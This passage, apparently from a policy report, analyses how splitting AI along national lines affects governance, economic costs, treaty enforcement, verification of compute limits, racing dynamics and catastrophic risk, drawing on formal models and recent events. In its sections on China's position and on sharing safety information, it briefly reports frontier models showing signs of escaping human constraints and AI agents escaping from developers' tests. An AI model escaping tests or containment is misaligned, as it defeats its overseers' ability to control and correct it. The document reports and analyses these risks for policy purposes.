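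The results are mixed on the paper's own three tests. The institutions seldom contradict one another, although two scientific panels now cover much of the same ground and Bengio sits on both. They coordinate in some useful ways, since Chinese companies borrowed from the Seoul commitments and the EU's code calls for similar frameworks. The gaps are a much bigger problem. Cihon and colleagues named two dangers that international law did not clearly cover: AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that can do every task better than people. Six years later, there is no treaty on either. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China did not help draft it.

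This record does not show that a central institution would have filled the gaps. The United States would probably have stayed out or insisted on weak rules. Cihon and colleagues accept that the real obstacle may be rivalry between states rather than how they organise their talks.

### How much do governments worry about catastrophe?

Many governments outside the two leading powers have other priorities. According to a Stanford FSI memo on the Stanford and Carnegie workshop of June 2026, debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risks that countries share, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered diseases or agents that escape control. Middle powers and emerging economies worry more about depending on foreign suppliers, losing jobs, and companies that extract their data and give little back. The memo summarises what experts said and is not based on a survey of governments.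 The workshop also took place five days after the order against Fable, when dependence was a prominent concern.

If the finding is right, it weakens the case for one obvious bargain, in which the United States promises reliable access to its best models and other countries promise to take safety precautions. Stanford FSI doubts that governments with more immediate economic problems would care much about safety commitments aimed at preventing catastrophe. It thinks this could change if widely available models caused serious harm across borders, for example by disabling power grids or hospitals.

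China's position is different because it has its own frontier developers to worry about. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

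The essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", matters because officials read Qiushi to learn the party's priorities, but it is not a regulation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators paid more attention to content than to catastrophic risks.

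Beijing could turn the warning into policy without anyone else's agreement. It could use its existing chatbot registration process to require Moonshot and DeepSeek to publish a safety framework and name the point at which they would stop.

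## What does fragmentation cost, and how much harder does it make agreement?

A government can set safety rules for its own developers, but it needs other countries' cooperation to spread the cost of a model across foreign users or to stop a foreign laboratory from training a dangerous one. Fragmentation therefore makes AI more expensive and makes agreements about it harder to reach and enforce.

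### What economists have modelled

Nobody has directly measured what dividing AI along national lines costs. Economists have instead modelled related divisions by simulating a simplified world economy with and without a barrier and comparing the results.

*Cold War II?* (IMF, 2023) considers a world in which two blocs stop all trade with each other. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021) considers cuts only to trade in high-tech goods, and *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025) considers restrictions on the movement of data. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) and *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) include AI in their models. The WTO has estimated how much AI could add to trade by 2040, and *AI set to transform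 global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (Reuters, 2025) gives the matching figure for GDP.

| Model | Scenario | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Two blocs, based on a UN vote on Ukraine, stop trading with each other | No split | World GDP 2.5% lower, or up to 7% if economies adjust badly |
| Cerdeiro and colleagues | Rival powers almost stop trading electronics, machinery and vehicles | IMF forecast of October 2020 | Losses of around 5% of GDP in many economies |
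| OECD/WTO | Each bloc approves data transfers to the other case by case | Economy of 2017 with existing data rules | World GDP 0.94% lower |
| OECD/WTO | Every country does this to every other | The same | World GDP 4.53% lower |
| Cerutti and colleagues | Poorer countries except China get half the productivity gain from AI | Unrestricted access to AI | About 1 percentage point less output growth in those countries over ten years |
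| Toledo and Montes-Rojas | Moderate political tension makes investing abroad more expensive | No fragmentation | 0.42% to 1.02% of lifetime consumption lost |
| WTO | AI spreads, and countries catch up technologically to different degrees | 2040 without advances in AI | Trade 34% to 37% higher, GDP 12% to 13% higher |

The WTO's figures show how much the world could gain from AI, but not how much of that gain fragmentation would destroy.

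Cerdeiro and colleagues count three losses: exporters lose customers, workers and capital move into less productive industries, and knowledge spreads more slowly between countries, which is the loss most relevant to AI. They estimate that foreign research added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in leading economies between 2000 and 2013. For eight years, their model removes the part that came from rivals. Some countries can still gain. Mexico's potential output rises in all six versions of the split when the model includes only the movement of workers and capital, because Mexican factories face less competition in the American market. But the paper's category of "high-tech goods" includes cars but not cloud services or chatbots, and the model leaves out any industry that a government might build to replace lost imports.

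The OECD and WTO find that the economic effect of data rules depends heavily on their type. If every country required companies to store a copy of their data domestically but let the data move abroad, world GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. Abolishing all rules on data flows would lower GDP by 0.91%, because customers would trust foreign companies less. Moderate safeguards in every country would raise it by 1.77%. The estimate of trust comes from a small survey of businesses, and the economic data predate modern chatbots, so the ranking of the policies is more reliable than the exact figures.

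The closest estimate of what restricted access to AI would cost is the one by Cerutti and colleagues, who work at the IMF. They calculate each region's productivity gain from AI as

gain = (*P* × *E*) / (*P*₀ × *E*₀) × *A* × benchmark gain

where *P* is how well prepared the region is to use AI, *E* is the share of its jobs that AI could affect, and *P*₀ and *E*₀ are the same quantities for a benchmark country. *A* is access to AI technology, which equals 1 when nothing restricts it. With full access and fast progress in AI, output in low-income countries is 2.7% higher after ten years. The restricted scenario sets *A* to 0.5 for them and for emerging economies other than China, and Cerutti and colleagues report that this costs those countries about 1 percentage point of growth. The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Export controls on chips could push the true figure lower, while free Chinese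 models could push it higher.

Toledo and Montes-Rojas's model deserves less weight, although it is the only one in the table that combines AI investment with political tension. They set the friction on foreign investment at 0.0102 × (1 + 0.0513*G*), where *G* is political distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from moderate tension (0.3) to extreme tension (0.9) raises that friction by about 3%, yet the modelled loss grows roughly fivefold. They attribute this to limits on how much companies can borrow, but such a large jump from such a small change makes the result look fragile. The paper also wrongly places most advanced chip packaging in the Netherlands.

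In the models, poorer countries generally stand to lose more. *AI in a Fragmenting World* adds an exception for "connector" economies, which keep trade and technology links with several partners. They could gain business that rivals no longer do with each other, and might even end up better off than they would without fragmentation.

The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the current cost of fragmentation at $213 billion to $307 billion a year, roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of world output, but this covers trade and finance in general. IDC's *The high cost of sovereignty in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that companies' integration costs could triple as they run parallel systems in different regions. IDC is a market research firm that advises technology buyers, so its forecast is better evidence of what businesses expect than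 of what they will pay. The report gives one concrete case of duplication, a European cloud that Amazon opened in January 2026. It is physically separate from Amazon's other data centres, and Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on it by 2040.

### Paying for the same model ten times

Training a model is expensive, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use it. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the model serves a billion people. The cost is $1 per person. If those people live in ten closed markets of 100 million, and each market trains its own model for $1 billion, the cost is $10 per person. The table adds two other arrangements, again with invented numbers.

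| Arrangement | Total cost of training | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | $1 billion | $1 |
| Ten closed markets, each with its own model | $10 billion | $10 |
| One open-weight model, which each market adapts for $20 million | $1.2 billion | $1.20 |
| Three developers competing in all ten markets | $3 billion | $3 |

Open weights remove most of the duplication because each market pays only for the changes it wants. If a foreign developer has paid for the original model and gives it away, the cost to each market falls to 20 cents a person. That saving lasts only as long as someone keeps releasing good open-weight models.

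The tenfold difference in training cost per person also overstates the effect on users' bills, because running a model costs money every time somebody uses it. If running costs are $20 a person, the total is $21 with a shared model and $30 with national ones, which is 43% more. A government may also refuse to spend the full $1 billion and train a weaker model instead, in which case duplication reduces the quality of the model its citizens use.

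### What the extra money buys

A national model may be worth its extra cost, but Tanner and colleagues warn that such systems could perform worse than foreign ones and become "stranded or underused investment".

Competition is a weak argument for closed markets. A single worldwide supplier might charge far more than the $1 it costs to train the model, but buyers in ten closed markets with one supplier each would still face a monopoly. Three developers selling everywhere would give buyers a choice at a total training cost of $3. National funding helps competition most when the new developer can also sell abroad.

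Local fit is a better argument, though it rarely requires building a model from scratch. Adapting an open-weight model can add a language or a country's laws for much less money. This doesn't always work, as the Thai and Swedish models tested in Seoul showed.

The strongest reason to pay more for a national model is insurance against losing access to foreign AI. *Programmable Sovereignty*, published by the Portulans Institute, argues that only two states can pursue a complete AI stack and that either can exploit all other states' dependence with little or no warning. Suppose losing foreign AI would cost each person in one of the ten markets $300, and a national model would prevent the whole loss. The national model costs $9 more per person than a share in the common model, so it is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 3%.

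Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper and may provide most of the same protection. If it would prevent $240 of the $300 loss, the national model prevents only $60 more and costs another $8.80. The national model is then worth the extra money only if the chance of a cut-off is above about 15%. Neither model would help much if the foreign supplier also withheld chips, which is why some governments spend more on data centres than on models.

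### Forty-five deals or one standard

Governments could save developers money by accepting one another's safety tests. Under mutual recognition, a test that Japan accepts would also count in Canada. Ten jurisdictions that negotiate in pairs need 45 agreements. Each of the ten has nine possible partners, which makes 90, but this counts every pair twice. In general, *n* jurisdictions need

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

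agreements. Twenty would need 190. If ten jurisdictions instead recognise one common standard, they need only ten links, and an eleventh adds one link rather than ten new negotiations.

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, and none of them is bound to accept another's results. Even one agreement can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement for human medicines did not fully take effect until July 2019. Each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough.

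The arithmetic makes a common standard look slightly easier than it is, because ten governments have to accept the same text and any of them can delay it. Agreeing only on the test and not on the pass mark, along the lines Wasi and colleagues propose, would make this easier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is more pessimistic, arguing that global governance is no longer the goal and that companies should learn to navigate incompatible rules. This is sensible advice for a company selling office software, but it doesn't help a government worried about what a foreign laboratory is training.

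### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

Countries that share a standard usually benefit from keeping to it, because their companies can sell to one another. But with a limit on AI training, each country would like the others to obey while it keeps training. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, studied this problem in environmental treaties, notably in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) and *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Because no world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, a treaty lasts only if its members do better by staying than by leaving, and if they would carry out any punishment they threaten.

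In an invented example with ten equal countries, each country that limits its training gives up benefits worth 10 and makes every country, including itself, safer by an amount worth 4. No country would do this alone, because it would lose 6 overall. If two countries did it together, each would still lose 2, but if three did, each would gain 2.

| Members of the treaty | Gain to each member | Gain to one member if it leaves |
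|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0, because the other two give up |
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 30 | 36 |

The three-member treaty is self-enforcing because if one country leaves, the limit is no longer worthwhile for the other two, and everyone loses. With ten members, a country that leaves saves the cost of 10 and still benefits from the safety the other nine provide. The nine could threaten to abandon the treaty in response, but each would give up a gain of 26 by doing so, and the country that left knows this. In this example, countries leave until only three members remain, and the world gets 90 of the 300 it could have gained.

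More parties make each member less essential and the threat of collective punishment less believable. Barrett found that a self-enforcing treaty can keep many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway. The temptation not to cooperate could be greater in AI, where a country that kept training might also overtake its rivals.

Negotiators can escape this trap by making membership more valuable. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave countries an economic reason to join and remain. An AI treaty could similarly reserve advanced chips or access to the best models for its members. Fragmentation weakens this method because a country with its own chips, clouds and models has much less to lose from exclusion than one that depends on foreign chips.

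### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Members also need to know whether others are keeping their promises. A large training run is hard to hide completely. If a treaty forbade runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a cluster of 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of its top speed would need about 96 days to reach that limit and would draw roughly 40 megawatts.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check such limits in "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). A treaty could apply it as follows:

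1. Governments register advanced chips when they leave the factory, and inspectors check that the chips are where their owners say they are.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps the code, the training data and regular copies of the weights from every large run.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run.
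5. They repeat a short part of that run to confirm that the records are genuine, then add up the operations.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a country had 100,000 chips and used 5,000 of them for a secret run, a sample of 100 would miss all 5,000 only about 0.6% of the time. The method fails if the country has a large stock of unregistered chips, so smuggling and undeclared factories are a bigger danger than false records.

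Every step is harder when there are several families of chips. Huawei and Nvidia would both have to add the recording software, and each government would want to examine the other's software for hidden flaws. Repeating part of a run is also less conclusive on a different chip, because the two chips round numbers differently. Inspectors would have to either accept small discrepancies, which a cheat could exploit, or use the same kind of chip as the developer. In the second case, American inspectors would be relying on Chinese hardware to check China, and vice versa.

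Even counting operations requires a common unit. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a simple count would treat two similar uses of the chip differently. A treaty could use total processing performance, the measure in the American chip rules, which already adjusts for this difference.

Separate clouds create another gap. A developer could do 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each of three cloud companies in different countries and then combine the results. Each company would see only 40% of the limit, but the whole run would exceed it by 20%. Inspectors could catch this only by comparing customer records from all three.

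Secrecy laws may keep those records apart. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The US deemed-export rule could require a licence before a Chinese inspector saw controlled chip technology. Governments could write exceptions for treaty inspectors, but they would also have to protect trade secrets and military work. Nuclear specialists faced a similar problem and designed "information barriers", devices that measure a warhead and show only whether it passes. An AI version might confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the weights, if both sides trusted the device.

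Even a perfect count of computing operations would leave some dangers unchecked, because better training methods produce the same ability with less computing. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and each reduction would need another agreement.

### Who has to agree first

Most countries can't train a frontier model, so a treaty to limit such training doesn't need them at the start. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. An agreement between them would need one negotiation and two inspection systems, while separate agreements between every pair of ten countries would need 45 negotiations and ten inspection systems.

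Barrett's reasoning also favours a small group in which each member's participation matters a lot. Suppose in the earlier example that only two countries train frontier models, and that each one's restraint is worth 8 rather than 4 to each country. If both limit their training, each gains 6. If either withdraws, the other has no reason to continue, and both get nothing. The treaty is therefore self-enforcing, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

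The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground, and then invited other countries to join. More than a hundred did, but France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

As computing gets cheaper and other developers catch up, an AI treaty between two countries would face the same problem. It would also need help from third countries from the start, because American and Chinese companies rent data centres abroad and rely on foreign suppliers for chips and chipmaking machines. These suppliers could help the two powers bring in later developers by refusing to sell large numbers of chips to countries that reject inspections. That would work less well against a country that could make its own chips.

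## Why might fragmentation raise the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Without a treaty, each country decides for itself how fast to develop AI and how much danger to accept. In the worst cases, people could lose the ability to correct or switch off an AI system, or somebody could use AI to kill enormous numbers of people, for instance by designing a disease. Competition over AI could also start a war between great powers. Most formal research on how rivalry could lead to such outcomes is about racing, in which developers drop precautions to finish first.

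### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

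A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

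*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the answer is above 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose *s* = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The chance rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for better-informed teams. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
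|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When teams know everybody's capability, an extra team always raises the danger. When they know nobody's, it does so as soon as *en* exceeds μ. When each knows only its own, the effect depends on μ. Once μ is at least *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, the chance of disaster is

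[(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1) / μ]ⁿ / (*n* + 1)

At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two if μ is below about 3.8, and less dangerous if μ is higher. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Fragmentation adds enmity between teams, because a government is likely to fear a rival state's victory more than a company fears a competitor's. In the model's two-team example with a 50% chance of disaster, halving enmity (*e*) reduces that chance to zero. Whether fragmentation also adds teams is less clear, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete even if the rest of the world had no AI industry.

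### Luck, laggards and secrets

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys more.

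Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues had concluded that information generally makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is very decisive. States compete less when they discover that the gap between them is wide, but cut corners when they discover that it is narrow. The first effect is larger in less decisive races, so secrecy between blocs would make those races more dangerous.

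*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait and learn more before they use a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will gamble on an unsafe version because it has little chance of winning otherwise, so the danger falls if it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

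China's best models have been three to fourteen months behind America's, so China still seems close enough to compete. American chip controls could therefore reduce the danger by pushing China too far behind to compete, or increase it by leaving China just close enough to take dangerous risks to catch up. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness well enough to say which is more likely.

Two newer models concern companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

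*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts the chance of catastrophe in a similar race at 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If three laboratories obeyed a common speed limit that maximised their joint profits, the chance would be 6%, and the most dangerous period of development would last 69 months instead of 18. But the 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are better evidence that competition adds danger than of how much it adds.

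### Would rivals really race?

If a disaster would ruin everybody, rivals have a selfish reason to be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses without any agreement or regulator until safety research or its rival catches up. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China.

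Firms in the model see each other's progress. If a firm could hide new capabilities for a while, it could build a larger lead before its rival responded, and restraint would be harder to sustain. Fragmentation makes capabilities easier to hide. Firms in the model also know how dangerous their AI is, whereas governments disagree about the danger. A state that thinks the danger is small will race even if it is wrong.

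Other critics doubt that an AI race has a prize to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. An essay in Lawfare argues that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often helps its followers catch up. The popularity of distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, supports the point about leaks. Even if these critics are right, governments might still race if they believe there is a prize.

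*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are alike, a result that favours separate technologies. It also finds that firms sometimes wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiments.

### From racing to war

A government that expects a rival's AI to change the balance of power may attack before that happens, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to find. In a crisis, a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate might launch its missiles while it still could. Fragmentation could add to these dangers because each side would be less sure of what the other can do and would have less trade to lose.

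The history of arms races gives this argument only limited support. Emery-Xu and colleagues review studies of whether arms races lead to war. Early studies found that they did, but later ones found a link only for some kinds of race. One found no increase in conflict from nuclear build-ups or from races between bitter rivals, and both conditions arguably apply to the United States and China. But fear of retaliation may explain that result, and an AI system that could find every missile submarine would weaken that fear.

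### One mistake among many actors

Even developers with no wish to race can cause a disaster if enough of them decide separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can do something that affects everyone. Suppose that several laboratories could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging this to be safe. All *n* of them get it right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

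1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the chance is about 10% with five laboratories and about 33% with twenty. The risk rises even if all of them are careful and well-meaning, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and in a larger group that laboratory is likely to overestimate the benefits by more.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share their evidence, hold a vote, or set a higher bar for acting alone. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines. Laws can impose the same restraint within a country, but internationally they may only shift the problem to governments, because the most permissive one can allow what the others forbid.

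The 33% figure depends on the laboratories judging independently. But they read the same research and use some of the same tests, so they will often be right or wrong together. If the twenty laboratories formed four groups whose members always agreed, the chance would be 8%.

The formula also assumes that all twenty have a dangerous model to publish. Most national projects lag well behind the frontier, and many only adapt foreign models. If only three could build a dangerous model, the chance would be 6%. The others may be able to do so later, as computing gets cheaper, so the main benefit of their lag is time to prepare defences.

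The carelessness of one laboratory can matter more than the number of laboratories. If errors are independent, four laboratories with a 1% chance of error and one with a 20% chance have a 23% chance of at least one error, more than double the chance for five laboratories at 2% each. A new national project therefore adds much more danger if it is capable and careless than if it is about as careful as the others. Open weights make this worse because nobody can recall them after release.

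The best argument against the unilateralist's curse comes from Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the idea. They admit that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by ignoring their peers, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on the same concession. But people may remember the successes better than the failures, and a good average is little reassurance when one failure could kill millions. The objection is stronger against a general rule of conformity than against special caution about irreversible acts.

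### Warnings that stop at the border

Bad information about a rival can start an unnecessary race. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, but at first he told nobody. After war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American project, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

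Secrecy also hides accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

The record on sharing safety information in AI is mixed so far. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests, so developers in China could also learn from the incidents. British and American testers published the weaknesses of Moonshot's Kimi K3. But the American order of June 2026 created a classified process for testing hacking ability, and China is outside the international network of AI safety institutes. There is no well-known case yet of an AI accident that a foreign government could have prevented by passing on a warning.

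The United States and China took a step towards sharing such warnings in September 2026. During President Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials had previously discussed early warnings of possible threats. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the channel, but the quoted sentences do not define an incident or, unlike the EU's code, set a deadline for reporting one. A channel between governments also can't help with an accident that a company hasn't reported to its own government.

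Sharing safety methods could have more lasting benefits than sharing news of accidents. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that rivals can sometimes avoid a race if the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research in return. Export controls that cover the shared knowledge would make this bargain harder.

But developers may respond to better safety methods by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues find that speeding up can cancel the whole benefit. Details of a flaw can also help criminals exploit it before the developer fixes it.

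Gan finds that complete openness would have a much larger effect. If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about AI capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who read the discoveries without publishing their own. It also defines catastrophe as a loss of control, so it excludes the help that publication would give someone designing a weapon.

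### What one developer's restraint can achieve

A developer worried about these risks can slow down on its own, but it risks losing its lead. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to make the model's weights more secure and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

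*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the finished model came out six weeks late, Anthropic would lose between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

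The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure the group considers slightly too low. Anthropic continues its other research during the delay, so it can still improve the methods it will use in January.

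The group expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model for research on stronger ones. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

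Rivals' reactions could increase or reduce these effects. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize for winning is large enough relative to what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. With three laboratories, the prize has to be worth more than three times that amount. If it is worth less, they speed up. In the main version of the model, a large slowdown by one laboratory makes the others slow down only part of the way, and it achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

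Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful that a good example can influence other companies. Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of one of its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in believing that this works, but the mechanism is plausible.

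Fragmentation also weakens the pressure that engineers and customers put on AI developers to be careful. An engineer with offers from Anthropic and OpenAI can choose the more careful company, and so can a customer in London. Far fewer engineers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek, and Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, so the pressure on Chinese developers has to come from elsewhere. They can still copy good methods that others publish, and Moonshot's decision to leave hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that some will take their own precautions.

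Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much a country can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland argues that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement.

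## Why might fragmentation lower the risk of catastrophe, and which effect is larger?

If the world relied on a single AI system, one hidden flaw could affect every hospital, bank and army that used the system, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Separate national systems might reduce both dangers, and dividing the world's chips and researchers might also delay the most dangerous AI.

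### What is wrong with everyone using the same model?

Farmers who all plant the same variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. By analogy, researchers call heavy reliance on one AI model, or on a few similar ones, a monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without a disaster.

In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. A firm can rank the candidates privately, with its own errors, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. However accurate the private rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though they would hire better people if neither used it. This result requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate private rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's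 first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's choice is based on a less accurate ranking.

Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. With a standard formula for ranking errors, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires are worth an average total of 12.36 when both firms use the algorithm and 12.41 when both use private rankings, because a fresh ranking gives the second firm a chance to spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked. Similarly, two governments that used the same model to search their power grids for flaws would tend to miss the same ones.

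The loss in this example is tiny, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people have exaggerated the problem. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate decision-makers also share biases and information, so variety helps less than simple models suggest. Firms that can profit from new information will also look for it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit to the damage in a hiring market. A single system can also combine many estimates. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, such a system chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both beat one ordinary algorithm.

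These replies concern the average quality of many decisions, so they apply less well to a rare, irreversible mistake. A combined system would still give its owner great power.

### Three models that each fail 10% of the time

Suppose three models each have an independent 10% chance of failing. All three fail with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, and at least one fails with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

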